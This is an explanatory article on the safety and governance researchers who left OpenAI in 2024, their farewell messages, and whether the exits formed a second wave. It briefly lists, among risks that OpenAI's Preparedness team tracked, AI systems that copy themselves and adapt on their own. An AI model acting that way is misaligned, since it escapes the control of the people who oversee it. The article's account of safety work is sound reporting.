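# The safety and governance researchers who left OpenAI in late 2024

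## OpenAI's safety teams and the departures of 2024

OpenAI is the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT. In October and November 2024, several of its staff who worked on AI safety or AI governance (the rules, institutions and company decisions that steer how people build and use AI) left. They included Lilian Weng, Richard Ngo, Rosie Campbell and Steven Adler, and their farewell statements ranged from warm to alarmed. The two leaders of OpenAI's best-known safety team had already left in May, and the autumn departures may have been a continuation of those exits or a separate wave.

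OpenAI's charter commits it to developing artificial general intelligence, or AGI, in a way that "benefits all of humanity". The company uses AGI to mean autonomous systems that can do most economically valuable work (Goldman, *Exodus at OpenAI*, 2024). In 2023 and 2024 a nonprofit controlled the business, a capped-profit partnership that dated from 2019, according to NBC San Diego. The nonprofit's board could therefore dismiss the chief executive, and in November 2023 it fired Sam Altman and removed the company's president, Greg Brockman, as chairman. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, was one of the directors behind the move. Employees and investors revolted, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella helped negotiate a settlement, and Altman returned after five days. Sutskever apologised, and three directors who focused on AGI safety lost their seats. The dispute was not only about safety,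 although many people at OpenAI came to see it as a fight that the safety side lost. Mira Murati, who was briefly chief executive during the crisis, gave evidence in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company and complained about Altman's candour, saying he would tell one person one thing and the next person the opposite (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026).

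### Who worked on what

A month after the crisis, OpenAI had three technical safety teams and a separate policy group. In the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, Madry (2023), the head of the newest technical team, sorted the technical teams by the harm each tried to prevent.

Safety Systems, which Weng built up after the release of GPT-4, protected the company's products from people who wanted to exploit them. The Superalignment team, under Sutskever and Jan Leike, worried about "bad AIs doing bad things to people". It studied alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend, particularly for systems much more capable than any human. Aleksander Madry's team, Preparedness, dealt with people who might use AI to cause a catastrophe.

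Safety Systems and Preparedness differed mostly in when the risks they worked on would arise. McKay writes in *OpenAI Outlines “Preparedness Framework” to Systematically Track and Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that Safety Systems handled the misuse of current models. Preparedness looked at dangers that would arise as the most advanced models improved. OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness* lists these as personalised persuasion, cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and AI systems that copy themselves and adapt on their own. The team would test models for these abilities, score the results and forecast how later models would score.

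Under the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI released in December 2023, a score above a set threshold called for extra precautions. Madry said the document would also specify when to halt a model's deployment or development. An advisory group with members from all three safety teams, product and research would make recommendations to leadership, which would decide. The board could reverse leadership's decision, but when the framework was released, Adam D'Angelo was the only board member left from the group that had fired Altman in November 2023.

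The policy group worked on governance questions rather than the safety of a particular product. Adler, who joined it after working on GPT-4, described its history in *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, a 2025 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. As the governance team, it worked on a paper about regulating the most advanced models and on compute governance, which means steering AI through the chips it needs. It also helped make testing for dangerous capabilities an established practice among AI companies. By Adler's account, the team then saw that it had got these topics onto the policy agenda and looked for harder ones. Under Miles Brundage, it settled on the question of what it would mean to be ready if OpenAI or anyone else built AGI.

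That group became the AGI Readiness team. Adler's main project there was "personhood credentials", a cryptographic way for people online to prove that they are human without revealing who they are. Campbell testified at the Musk trial that the team thought about the risks of AGI and how to reduce them, and The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that it was particularly concerned about "concentrations of power" in a few companies. Such work could inform a decision about a model but could not by itself change the model, so it depended on others in the company wanting the advice. OpenAI disbanded the team in October 2024, when Brundage left, according to Obsolete's *End of an Era*.

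Understandably, outsiders have often confused AGI Readiness with Preparedness. A podcast host who had followed OpenAI closely for years asked Adler about his "preparedness chapter", and Adler explained that he was never on the Preparedness team. He had worked on the team's framework from the governance side.

### The exits of May 2024

A few people left OpenAI before the better-known departures. William Saunders resigned from the Superalignment team in February 2024 and declined to comment when asked why. Daniel Kokotajlo left the governance team in April after "losing confidence that [OpenAI] would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", as Gizmodo quoted him. Cullen O'Keefe, who had worked in governance for more than four years, left the same month.

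The Superalignment team then lost both its leaders on 14 May 2024. Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI after almost a decade, and Leike followed within hours with a post that read "I resigned", as Hetzner (2024) recounted in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues*. OpenAI had set up the team in July 2023, promised it 20% of the computing power the company then had, and given it four years to solve the core technical problems of controlling superhuman AI, but the team lasted ten months.

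The two men left on very different terms, at least in public. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was "both safe and beneficial", and that he had a personal project to pursue. Leike kept quiet for three days, then published a thread on 17 May in which he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products." He said he had disagreed with the leadership about the company's core priorities for quite some time, and that much more of its effort should go into preparing for the next generations of models. He also said his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. The same day, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) cited a Bloomberg report that OpenAI had dissolved the Superalignment team.

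Much of Leike's complaint is a judgement about priorities, which an outsider can hardly test, but the part about computing power is more concrete. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) anonymously that it never received anything close to the promised 20%. One of them added that nobody had ever defined the promise. It could have meant 20% in each of four years, 5% a year, or almost nothing until the fourth year, so OpenAI might have argued that it still had time to deliver. But the six people's agreement on how little the team got is decent support for Leike.

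OpenAI moved some of the work into its research division under John Schulman, a co-founder who took the new title of Head of Alignment Science, according to Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards*. On 28 May the board formed a Safety and Security Committee to advise it on critical safety decisions. OpenAI (2024) named four directors, including Altman, to lead the committee and also appointed Madry, Weng and Schulman, the heads of Preparedness, Safety Systems and Alignment Science. Schulman left in August and Weng in November, both within six months of the committee's formation.

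In May, the public also learned that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which are promises not to criticise the company. The agreements are a reason to read every farewell statement from the period with care.

### Weng, Ngo, Campbell and Adler

Weng was the most senior of the four and the only one who ran a technical safety team. She had been at OpenAI for about seven years and was vice president of research and safety when she left. She announced her resignation on 8 November 2024 and said her last day would be 15 November.

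Ngo, a governance researcher, resigned on 13 November. He had been at OpenAI since 2021 and had previously worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind. Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI* called his exit "particularly symbolic" because he had been in the field since 2018, well before it was fashionable, and had co-written one of its better-known papers, *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*. His boss, Brundage, had left three weeks earlier.

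Campbell published her farewell around 30 November, at the end of her last week. Press accounts of her career have been unreliable. During the Musk trial, for instance, Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) said she joined the AGI Readiness team in 2021, when no such team existed. By her own account, she joined OpenAI in mid-2021 to help set up safety policies and processes for the API, the service through which outside developers build on OpenAI's models. She later moved to the Policy Research team, where she worked closely with Brundage on governance and AGI readiness. Her subjects there included tests for dangerous capabilities, the governance of AI agents, and digital sentience, the question of whether an AI system could have experiences of its own. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding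 humanity* described her as a former leader of a Policy Frontiers team, which may well be right, though her farewell does not mention the title.

The mistake about 2021 matters because it makes someone who first worked at the company on everyday rules for a commercial product look like a specialist in long-term risks from the start.

OpenAI had been through a similar wave of departures before May 2024. Adler joined in December 2020 to manage product safety, when the company had about 180 people and no content policy. Within a week or so, his manager, Murati, called to tell him that a group of colleagues was leaving to found Anthropic, now one of OpenAI's main rivals. More people followed over the next two or three months, a period Adler remembers as "a moment of freefall of sorts". He said that in later crises, people at OpenAI cited it as proof that the company had survived this before.

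Adler moved from product safety to the early deployment of GPT-4, and then to the governance team, where he and Campbell led the work on dangerous-capability tests. His last team at OpenAI was AGI Readiness. Three of the four researchers thus came from the group around Brundage, and two of those three had first worked on product safety.

Reports are least precise about Adler's dates. He left in mid-November 2024, within days of Weng and Ngo, but did not announce it until 27 January 2025. The next day, *Another OpenAI researcher quits* (Nolan, 2025) reported that he had left "late last year after four years". NDTV's *OpenAI Researcher Resigns Citing Fear Of AI's Rapid Development* treated the news as a fresh resignation, although it quoted the post in which Adler gave the mid-November date. Counting back four years from the announcement also gives a start date that is wrong by a month or two.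 The leaving date matters more, because a timeline based on headlines would place his departure in January 2025 instead of with the others in November.

### The exits in order

The table covers people who worked on safety or governance and whose departures became public. It is surely incomplete, since junior staff can leave unreported. Some dates are only as exact as the reporting. The table omits executives with broader jobs, such as Murati, who left in September.

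| When | Who | Work at OpenAI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 February 2024 | William Saunders | Superalignment | His own post |
| April 2024 | Cullen O'Keefe | Governance | Gizmodo |
| April 2024 | Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance | Gizmodo |
| By mid-May 2024 | Leopold Aschenbrenner (OpenAI reportedly fired him for leaking information) | Safety research | Hetzner |
| By mid-May 2024 | Pavel Izmailov, Ryan Lowe | Safety research | Transformer |
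| 14 May 2024 | Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, co-head of Superalignment | Hetzner |
| 14 May 2024 | Jan Leike | Co-head of Superalignment | Hetzner |
| Between mid-May and late August 2024 | Steven Bills, Yuri Burda, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Todor Markov, Jonathan Uesato, Jeffrey Wu | AGI safety | Goldman |
| Between mid-May and mid-November 2024 | Carroll Wainwright | Safety research | Transformer |
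| August 2024 | John Schulman | Head of Alignment Science | Transformer |
| 23 October 2024 | Miles Brundage | Senior adviser for AGI readiness | Transformer |
| 8 November 2024 (last day 15 November) | Lilian Weng | Vice president of research and safety | Transformer |
| 13 November 2024 | Richard Ngo | Governance | Transformer |
| Mid-November 2024 (public on 27 January 2025) | Steven Adler | AGI Readiness | NDTV |
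| About 30 November 2024 | Rosie Campbell | Policy research and AGI readiness | PC Gamer |

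## Three answers to whether this was a second wave

Journalists have called the 2024 exits a wave, an exodus and a string of resignations, usually without defining these terms. The autumn exits should meet three conditions to count as a second wave. People should have left at a higher rate than before, exits should have fallen back towards their usual level after the earlier group left, and the departures should have had a common cause.

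The rate of departures matters more than the raw number because OpenAI was growing so fast. According to Obsolete, it had about 770 employees when the board fired Altman and about 1,700 by October 2024. A company twice the size will lose more people each month even if its employees are no unhappier. The group working on AGI safety shrank over the same months, so the raw number understates its losses, since losing three people is a heavier loss if the team has 15 members than if it has 30.

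The gap depends a lot on whom one counts. A list of only the famous names shows few departures in June and July, but several less well-known AGI safety researchers left over the summer.

People who never discuss leaving can still leave because of the same event. One person's exit can also prompt a colleague's, which links the two departures but doesn't explain why the first person left.

### A second wave over safety and the mission

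The best case for a second wave is that a new group left for new reasons, though with the same underlying worry that OpenAI was putting products and money ahead of safety. As an example of that worry, Meyer (2024), in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*, cites sources who told Fortune that staff had just nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. The people who left in the autumn mostly came from governance and product safety instead of the Superalignment team, and much had changed since Sutskever and Leike resigned in May. In September, news broke that OpenAI planned to restructure away from its nonprofit roots. The same month, OpenAI lost Murati, who according to Meyer had often had to settle arguments between safety-minded researchers and the commercial team. In October, OpenAI closed the AGI Readiness team.

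Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes Obsolete, made the argument about timing most directly. OpenAI had just raised $6.6 billion and reportedly had to become a for-profit public benefit corporation to keep the money. Lovely found it hard to believe that Brundage's exit in October had nothing to do with this.

Lovely also explained why an unhappy safety researcher might leave politely. Public criticism puts pressure on the company and may make regulation more likely, but it also discourages other safety-minded people from joining. If the leadership can still be persuaded, scaring those people away could do real harm, so a worried leaver might choose to keep quiet. This is plausible, but it makes the second-wave reading harder to test, because harsh and friendly farewells would both fit it.

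Few of the writers who link the exits to safety describe a second wave. PC Gamer wrote of a "wave of resignations" and said those who left often cited changes in company culture and a lack of investment in safety, but it counted Leike's May exit in the same wave as the November ones. Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year* reported that Campbell left amid concerns about safety practices. It said the period she found unsettling coincided with the failed attempt to remove Altman, but that it was unclear which changes she meant. Meyer thought many of the year's exits were "either explicitly or likely related" to OpenAI's shifting stance on safety, though Leike was the only former employee he quoted blaming the company's safety culture.

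Shakeel Hashim, who covered Ngo's resignation for Transformer, called it the latest in "a long list of departures of safety-minded employees", and he listed the spring and autumn departures together. He also pointed out that Ngo's letter was "not entirely negative" and that Ngo had other reasons for leaving besides his concerns.

Lovely went further than Hashim on motive, but not on timing. In October 2024 he wrote that OpenAI had lost most of its most safety-conscious employees since November 2023. He cited Fortune for the claim that more than half of the AGI safety staff had gone, although Fortune's story said nearly half. He also acknowledged that it was "completely possible" that Brundage had few complaints. In April 2025, in Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, he described an "exodus of leadership and safety staff in the last year" and reserved "earlier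 wave" for the people who had left to found Anthropic. If theirs was the first wave, the second would be all of 2024, including the May exits.

So the press mostly supports a shared cause, while the gap between May and the autumn is something readers have to supply for themselves.

### One long drain since November 2023

The alternative is that people worried about safety began leaving after the board crisis and kept leaving. When Sutskever and Leike resigned in May, Gizmodo described their exits as the latest in a series dating from the failed attempt to remove Altman. Eight months later, *Another OpenAI Researcher Quits, Calls AI “Terrifying” and a “Risky Gamble”* (Brooks, 2025) described abrupt resignations "since November 2023" and put Adler and Brundage in the same series as Sutskever. ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* covered Brundage's departure under the subheading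 "OpenAI's exodus continues".

Kokotajlo gave the fullest account of how such a drain would work. He told Goldman in August 2024 that the exits were not coordinated, "just people sort of individually giving up". He had worried about the company's culture before the board crisis, but the removal of the three safety-focused directors "sort of sealed the deal". He said it felt from then on as if Altman and Brockman were consolidating power, and people who thought mainly about AGI safety were "increasingly marginalized". He described a "chilling effect" on anyone trying to publish research on the risks of AGI, and said OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing say in what was appropriate to publish.

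This explains how one cause could produce exits spread over a year or more. People have different limits, and they don't act the moment they reach them. Kokotajlo himself started to consider leaving before November 2023 but didn't leave until April 2024, and he told Goldman he regretted not going sooner. If others took longer, someone who resigned in November 2024 could have been reacting to the same events as someone who resigned in February.

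Kokotajlo's evidence is limited because he spoke in August, before Weng, Ngo, Campbell and Adler had left. His remark describes the spring and summer, and applying it to these four is an extrapolation. He had also been out of the company for four months, though he still had friends working there on AGI safety. He told Goldman that he could not speak for everyone who had resigned and only suspected that their reasons matched his.

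Whether the drain was bad is a separate question. Goldman noted that prominent researchers such as Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun think the danger from AGI is overhyped. Someone who agrees with them could accept Kokotajlo's whole account and still conclude that OpenAI was right to care less about that danger.

### Separate decisions in a fast-growing company

Altman made the clearest case for ordinary turnover, although he was talking about executives. On 25 September 2024, Murati, chief research officer Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph, a vice president of research, announced they were leaving. In a note to staff quoted by Fortune (2024), Altman called leadership changes "a natural part of companies", especially demanding ones that grow quickly. According to Data Center Dynamics, he wrote that the three had decided "independently of each other and amicably". He admitted that such an abrupt change wasn't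 natural, and passed on Murati's explanation that there is never a good time, that a slower exit would have leaked, and that she wanted to leave while the company was doing well. At a conference in Turin, he also denied that the exits were connected to the plan to restructure.

The wider turnover does make this reading more credible. By late September, only three of OpenAI's 11 founders remained (Hetzner, 2024, *Sam Altman says it's relentless and all-consuming to run OpenAI teams*). One of them, Brockman, was on a sabbatical he called his "first time to relax" in nine years, according to Fortune. Tired people may well leave a demanding job even if they aren't worried about AGI.

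Lovely's own research offers some support here too. He checked four papers that Brundage had co-written in 2019 and 2020, and found that only five of the 29 authors who were then at OpenAI still worked there, though he may have counted some people twice. He conceded that five years is a very long time at a startup. But these departures are an awkward baseline for normal turnover, because some of those authors left to found Anthropic, reportedly after trying to push Altman out over safety. Anthropic disputes that account.

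Growth can also push people out by shrinking their jobs. Early employees at technology companies often lose parts of their role to senior people hired later, which Silicon Valley calls "getting layered". Meyer suggested that this may have been what finally led Brundage to leave, though Brundage had not said so himself. OpenAI had hired policy staff with backgrounds in government and politics, including Anna Makanju, a former national security official, and Chris Lehane, a veteran political operative. These hires took over some of the near-term policy work Brundage had once done.

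OpenAI's replies to the safety exits fit the career explanation, but the company never quite stated it. In May it had to answer Leike's criticism, so it talked about safety. Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024) reported that Altman and Brockman wrote that making a new technology safe for the first time "isn't easy" and that OpenAI had to "keep elevating" its safety work. When Kokotajlo described the exodus in August, a spokesperson told Goldman that OpenAI was proud of its record of "providing the most capable and safest AI systems" and that rigorous debate about AI risks was crucial.

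The tone was much friendlier in October, when Brundage left without attacking the company. OpenAI said it "fully" supported his decision to do policy research outside industry and was "deeply grateful" for his contributions, according to NBC DFW. Adler sounded much more alarmed in his January announcement, and Nolan's report on it included no comment from OpenAI.

The company later also pointed to how it organizes safety work. When Joaquin Quiñonero Candela gave up his role as head of Preparedness in 2025 for another job at OpenAI, a spokesperson told Obsolete that preparedness work was now spread over several teams and that a Safety Advisory Group oversaw all safety governance. Chloé Bakalar, OpenAI's head of ethics, left in summer 2026, less than a year after she joined. Female Invest's *OpenAI’s head of ethics leaves start-up less than a year after joining* quoted a spokesperson as saying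 that AI ethics "doesn't live with one owner or team". If that is right, one specialist's exit needn't do much damage, but it doesn't explain why the specialist left.

OpenAI did not deny in any of these replies that worries about safety had played a part. Altman's general comment about turnover also deserves somewhat less weight, because he made it while OpenAI was trying to raise money at a reported valuation of $150 billion. The AI critic Gary Marcus was telling investors that they should be "asking what is going on", so Altman had good reason to make the exits sound normal.

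### Where the three readings agree and where they part

Altman and Kokotajlo, who agree on little else, both said that people had decided to leave independently. The press accounts don't allege a joint plan either, so showing that nobody organised the exits doesn't settle whether they were a second wave.

The three readings also share much of their description of the company. OpenAI grew quickly, became more commercial and rearranged its policy work. Kokotajlo complained about the power of the communications and lobbying staff, and Meyer described senior political hires who narrowed an early employee's job. Kokotajlo and Meyer may well have been describing the same development, which one can see as a loss of independence for safety research or as a normal stage in a company's growth.

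The reasons people gave at the time should help distinguish the three answers. If the autumn departures were a separate wave, those who left should have cited something that happened after May, such as the end of AGI Readiness. If the departures were part of a long drain, they should have mentioned the board crisis or a gradual loss of trust. If they were ordinary career moves, people would mostly have talked about what they wanted to do next.

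How far those reasons can be trusted depends on whether the leavers could speak freely. Besides the non-disparagement agreements, fear for their shares or loyalty to colleagues who stayed could have made them soften their farewells. The four's later statements can help show whether they did, since people who had been holding back should have become more critical once it was safe. But they may also have become more critical because OpenAI's later actions changed their minds.

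If Brundage's departure and the closing of his team led others to leave, the autumn exits would have a shared cause that the May exits lacked, which helps the case for a second wave. But a reorganisation is also part of the case for ordinary turnover. It would show that the decisions were connected, but not whether safety had anything to do with them. Answering that requires knowing why OpenAI closed the team and whether its members could have continued their research elsewhere in the company.

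The motive is much the same in the second-wave and long-drain readings, so the number and timing of the exits matter most in choosing between them. A steady monthly rate from early 2024 onwards would favour a long drain. A quiet summer followed by a clear rise would favour a second wave, provided the summer still looks quiet once junior researchers are counted.

There is also disagreement about whether the work continued. If other staff took over the leavers' projects with similar resources and authority, OpenAI's claim that safety doesn't depend on particular people becomes more believable. If the projects lapsed, the leavers had better grounds to think the company no longer wanted them. But whether the work continued is better evidence of what OpenAI lost when they left than of why they left, because a company can replace people who left in protest and neglect the work of people who left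 for a better job.

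## What the four said when they left

All four wrote farewell messages, so nobody has to rely on anonymous sources for what they said. Weng's was the calmest and Adler's the most alarmed, with Campbell's and Ngo's in between. But Adler wasn't the most critical of OpenAI, though much of the press coverage confused alarm with criticism.

### Weng

Weng announced her exit on X a week before her last day. She thanked her colleagues, described what the Safety Systems team had achieved, and wrote that after seven years she felt "ready to reset and explore something new". She was "so proud of everyone" on the team and had "extremely high confidence" that it would keep thriving, according to AiNews' *OpenAI Loses Key Safety Researcher Lilian Weng Amid Leadership Changes*. She did not say what she would do next.

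She made no complaint about the company and gave no warning about AI. The only reason she offered was that she wanted a change.

Weng expressed confidence in the team that protected OpenAI's current models from misuse. Her confidence neither contradicts nor resolves the other three's worries, because someone could think that team was in excellent shape and still doubt that OpenAI was ready for AGI, the question Brundage's group had worked on.

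"Reset" suggests tiredness more than a quarrel, and some later evidence supports taking her at her word. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) relayed a report that she was rejoining OpenAI, which would be an odd choice if her departure had been a disguised protest. But that was more than a year and a half later, and she or the company could have changed by then.

### Campbell

Campbell wrote to her colleagues on Slack, then published the message on her Substack a few days later with a list of questions she wanted to work on. She wrote that the mission of safe and beneficial AGI had always driven her, and that now that Brundage had left and the AGI Readiness team was gone, she thought she could pursue it "more effectively externally". PC Gamer quoted Brundage using almost the same words about himself in October.

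She was glad that OpenAI had supported what she called a "neglected, slightly weird kind of policy research", including her own projects on digital sentience and AI agents. But it broke her heart "a little" that she couldn't see a place for herself at the company continuing this work.

This is the closest any of the four came to a specific grievance. She had lost room for a certain kind of research, but that doesn't necessarily mean OpenAI pushed her out. According to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, the company planned to fold the AGI Readiness team into other teams, so she could presumably have found another job there.

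Her plans fit that reading. She wanted to take a break and talk to a lot of people before committing to a new role, but she already had questions she wanted to explore. How far can tests for dangerous capabilities go as an approach to safety? What should people do about AI systems that might be sentient? How could people cooperate with systems that have something like goals? Several of these questions continue her work at OpenAI, which makes it more believable that she left to pursue that work rather than to escape it.

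Her other criticism was vaguer. She accepted that growth brings change, but said she had been "unsettled by some of the shifts" of roughly the past year. That period included the board crisis, the May resignations, the dispute over non-disparagement agreements and the plan to restructure the company, and she didn't say which of these she meant.

Campbell was more definite about "the loss of so many people who shaped our culture". So she saw the earlier exits as both a sign of what had gone wrong at OpenAI and part of it.

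She ended with four pieces of advice for her colleagues, after apologising in case this was presumptuous. She asked them to remember that the mission was not simply to "build AGI", because so much remained to be done to make sure it benefits humanity. She also asked them to take seriously the possibility that their current approach to safety "might not be sufficient" for the vastly more powerful systems they thought might come within the decade. The other two were to try to say true things even when they were inconvenient, and to act with "appropriate gravitas", since they were not making an ordinary tech product.

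Campbell's reminders can be read as criticism, since people don't usually remind colleagues of things they are already doing. On that reading, Campbell was describing a company that was forgetting half its mission, trusted its safety methods too much, avoided awkward truths and had started to treat AGI like an app.

That may be reading too much into it. In a company growing that fast, someone leaving after three and a half years might want to pass the old culture on to hundreds of newcomers without accusing anybody. Her advice about safety is harder to explain that way because it concerns whether the methods would work, not how people should behave, though she qualified it with "might".

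### Ngo

Ngo also wrote to his colleagues on Slack, but he shared the message on X the same day, a Wednesday. His last day, like Weng's, was that Friday. *AI 90 The Wall*, an issue of a weekly newsletter about AI, reprinted both the message and the post that introduced it. Ngo said in the post that the message contained nothing very surprising, but he asked people to read it more literally than most farewells because he had tried to write only what he believed.

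People pad their farewells with politeness, but if Ngo meant what he wrote, his praise counts as much as his doubts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, replied that he hoped Ngo would one day be free to say everything he believed. That's a fair point, since Ngo's message could be true and still leave out a lot.

Ngo wrote that there was "no single main driver" of his decision. He had worked under Brundage for three years, and it felt natural to leave after Brundage did. He also had "a lot of unanswered questions" about the "events of the last twelve months", and they had weakened his confidence that "my work here would benefit the world" in the long term. He had also felt drawn for some time to working more publicly, with a wider range of people.

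The twelve months probably allude to the board's firing of Altman, which happened a few days less than a year before 13 November 2024. Ngo didn't name the firing, and by "events" he may also have meant what came after it. He didn't accuse anyone. He complained that he still lacked answers a year later, and a researcher who lacks answers about how a company's leaders behaved has trouble judging whether his own work there does any good.

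In the best-known part of the message, Ngo recalled how "insanely ambitious" OpenAI had been when it set out to make AGI go well. The "making AGI" part seemed on track to him. But he and others had come to see that it was much harder to contribute "in a robustly positive way" to the "go well" part, particularly to preventing existential risks (dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its future).

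Work is "robustly positive" if it helps under many assumptions about how the future turns out. A lot of AI safety work arguably isn't like that. For instance, a method that makes a model easier to control also makes it easier to sell, and may therefore speed up the race to build the next one.

Data Center Dynamics and the copy in *AI 90 The Wall* both include the phrase "in a robustly positive way" in Ngo's sentence, but Transformer left it out without marking the cut. Without the phrase, it sounds as if Ngo couldn't get anything useful done at OpenAI, whereas in the longer version he is worried that well-meant work could do harm.

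He gave two explanations for the difficulty. Making strategy for a future nobody can see is inherently hard, and the scale of what AGI might mean can amplify people's "biases, rationalizations, and tribalism", including his own. This passage is largely about the whole field, though it is the one that sounds most like a verdict on OpenAI. He criticized the company in the sentence about trust, where he wrote "my work here".

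Ngo also said he had "really enjoyed" his time at OpenAI, "despite all the ups and downs". He had worked on forecasting, threat modelling (identifying how AI could cause serious harm) and the model specification, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. He planned to spend the next few months on mostly independent research into AI governance and the theory of alignment, and was not looking for another job straight away.

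He ended by saying that he expected the stakes to keep rising and hoped his colleagues would handle their part with "integrity, thoughtfulness, and clarity around when and how decisions actually serve the mission". The sharpest word in the message is "actually", which implies that not every decision OpenAI justified by its mission served it.

### Adler

Adler posted his thread on X on 27 January 2025, about ten weeks after he left OpenAI. He began by calling his time there "a wild ride with lots of chapters", including tests for dangerous capabilities, the safety and control of AI agents, and online identity. He said he would miss many parts of it.

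Adler's farewell was far more alarmed than the other three. He wrote that he was "pretty terrified by the pace of AI development". When he thought about where to raise a future family or how much to save for retirement, he wondered, "Will humanity even make it to that point?"

His fear rested on an argument, which Nolan quoted almost in full. No lab has a solution to alignment today, and the faster the labs race towards AGI, the less likely any of them is to find one in time. A lab that sincerely wants to be responsible can't fix this alone, because others "can still cut corners to catch up, maybe disastrously", which pushes everyone to go faster.

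Adler called this "a really bad equilibrium". In game theory, an equilibrium is a situation in which no player can do better by changing course alone. Every lab might prefer that all of them go slowly, but none wants to be the only slow one. If he is right, a more careful OpenAI would mostly just fall behind, and only rules that bind all the labs would help. Adler hoped the labs would be "candid about real safety regs needed to stop this".

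The argument depends on the labs being close together, since a lab with a lead of several years could slow down with little risk of being overtaken. On the day Adler posted, the labs did look close. Investors had just learned that DeepSeek, a Chinese company, might have matched or beaten the best American models for a fraction of the money. Altman called it "invigorating to have a new competitor" and said OpenAI would bring some releases forward. His response is a good example of what Adler was describing, although a company can release a product sooner without skimping on its safety.

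His other assumption, that speed makes solving alignment less likely, is easier to dispute, because faster progress also gives alignment researchers better models to study and better tools for studying them. Adler could reply that these would help little if the researchers run out of time to use them.

BGR's *ChatGPT Safety Researcher Quits, Says He's 'Pretty Terrified'* called it "interesting" that Adler went public just as the DeepSeek news crashed the market. He had left in November, so the news can't have caused his exit, but it may have influenced how people read his thread. Nolan described Adler as criticising a race among labs and "global superpowers", but the words she quoted mention only labs.

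### Alarm and criticism of OpenAI

The table compares what the four wrote at the time and leaves out their later remarks.

| | Weng | Campbell | Ngo | Adler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for leaving | Wanted something new after seven years | Brundage and the AGI Readiness team were gone, and she could do more outside | No single one: Brundage's exit, weaker trust, a wish to work more publicly | He gave none |
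| Criticism of OpenAI | None | Unsettling changes, lost colleagues, no place for her research | Unanswered questions about the past twelve months | None of OpenAI in particular |
| Criticism of the industry | None | None directly | AGI can bring out bias and tribalism | Labs are racing without a solution to alignment |
| Praise | Her team and its achievements | Exceptional colleagues, and support for unusual research | Colleagues and varied work | A "wild ride", much of which he would miss |
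| Advice | None in press reports | Remember the whole mission, question the safety approach, tell the truth, be serious | Act with integrity and be clear about what serves the mission | Labs should be candid about the regulation they need |
| Audience | The public, on X | Colleagues on Slack, then Substack readers | Colleagues on Slack, then the public on X | The public, on X |
| Delay before publication | None, a week before her last day | A few days after the Slack message | None, two days before his last day | About ten weeks after he left |
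| Next step | She didn't say | A break, then conversations about what to do | Mostly independent research | Reports mention no new job |

A researcher could be very alarmed about AI without being very critical of OpenAI, and vice versa. Adler feared for humanity's survival but blamed a race in which OpenAI was one of several competitors. Campbell and Ngo wrote far more gently, but their concerns were about OpenAI itself. Weng expressed little alarm or criticism. Leike had expressed both strongly in May, when he objected to OpenAI's priorities and warned that building smarter-than-human machines is "an inherently dangerous endeavor".

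The scales aren't fully independent. If no lab has solved alignment, then OpenAI hasn't either, which is a blunter claim than Campbell's line that the current approach "might not be sufficient". Adler's criticism of racing also applies to OpenAI. But he didn't say that OpenAI was worse than its rivals, and he allowed that a lab might truly want to act responsibly. His argument would be a reason to leave any of the big AI companies, or to stay at one and lobby for regulation.

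Adler's thread is the most frightening of the four farewells and one of the least informative about OpenAI. Someone who had never worked there could have written nearly all of it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made much the same argument when he told the Financial Times that the AGI race was heading for "the edge of a cliff". After four years at OpenAI, Adler knows more about the company than most people do, but his thread doesn't describe anything he saw there.

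The understated remarks in the other farewells are better evidence of why people left OpenAI in particular. Campbell said there was no longer a place for her research, and Ngo said he found it harder to trust that his work there did good.

It's not obvious whether Campbell's or Ngo's criticism is more serious. Campbell pointed to a decision everyone could see, the closing of a team, and gave it as her reason for leaving. Ngo's complaint was less specific and was one of several reasons he gave, but it arguably went deeper, because a company can reopen a team more easily than it can win back a researcher who doubts whether working there helps at all.

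The two had a lot in common otherwise. Both had worked closely with Brundage and mentioned his exit. They both split OpenAI's mission into building AGI and making it turn out well, and worried about the second half. They may have sounded alike because they had seen the same thing happen or because they had spent three years in the same conversations, and we can't tell which from their wording.

None of the three explanations for the exits neatly fits all the farewells. Campbell and Ngo each mentioned a new event, Brundage's departure, which fits a second wave, but they also looked back over about a year, which fits a long drain. Both described a slow loss of confidence and then an event in October that made it a good time to leave. Weng's farewell best fits ordinary turnover. Adler gave no reason for leaving, so his thread shouldn't count as evidence for any explanation, even though he sounded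 alarmed.

None of the four announced a new employer. This is weak evidence against the idea that these were routine career moves, since people making such moves often have the next job lined up. But a senior researcher at OpenAI could afford a break and would have plenty of offers afterwards, and people about to join a start-up often keep it to themselves for a while.

### How the press told it

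Most reporters quoted the farewells accurately. The problems are mainly in the headlines and opening lines, where reporters had to give a reason for leaving in a few words and usually chose safety.

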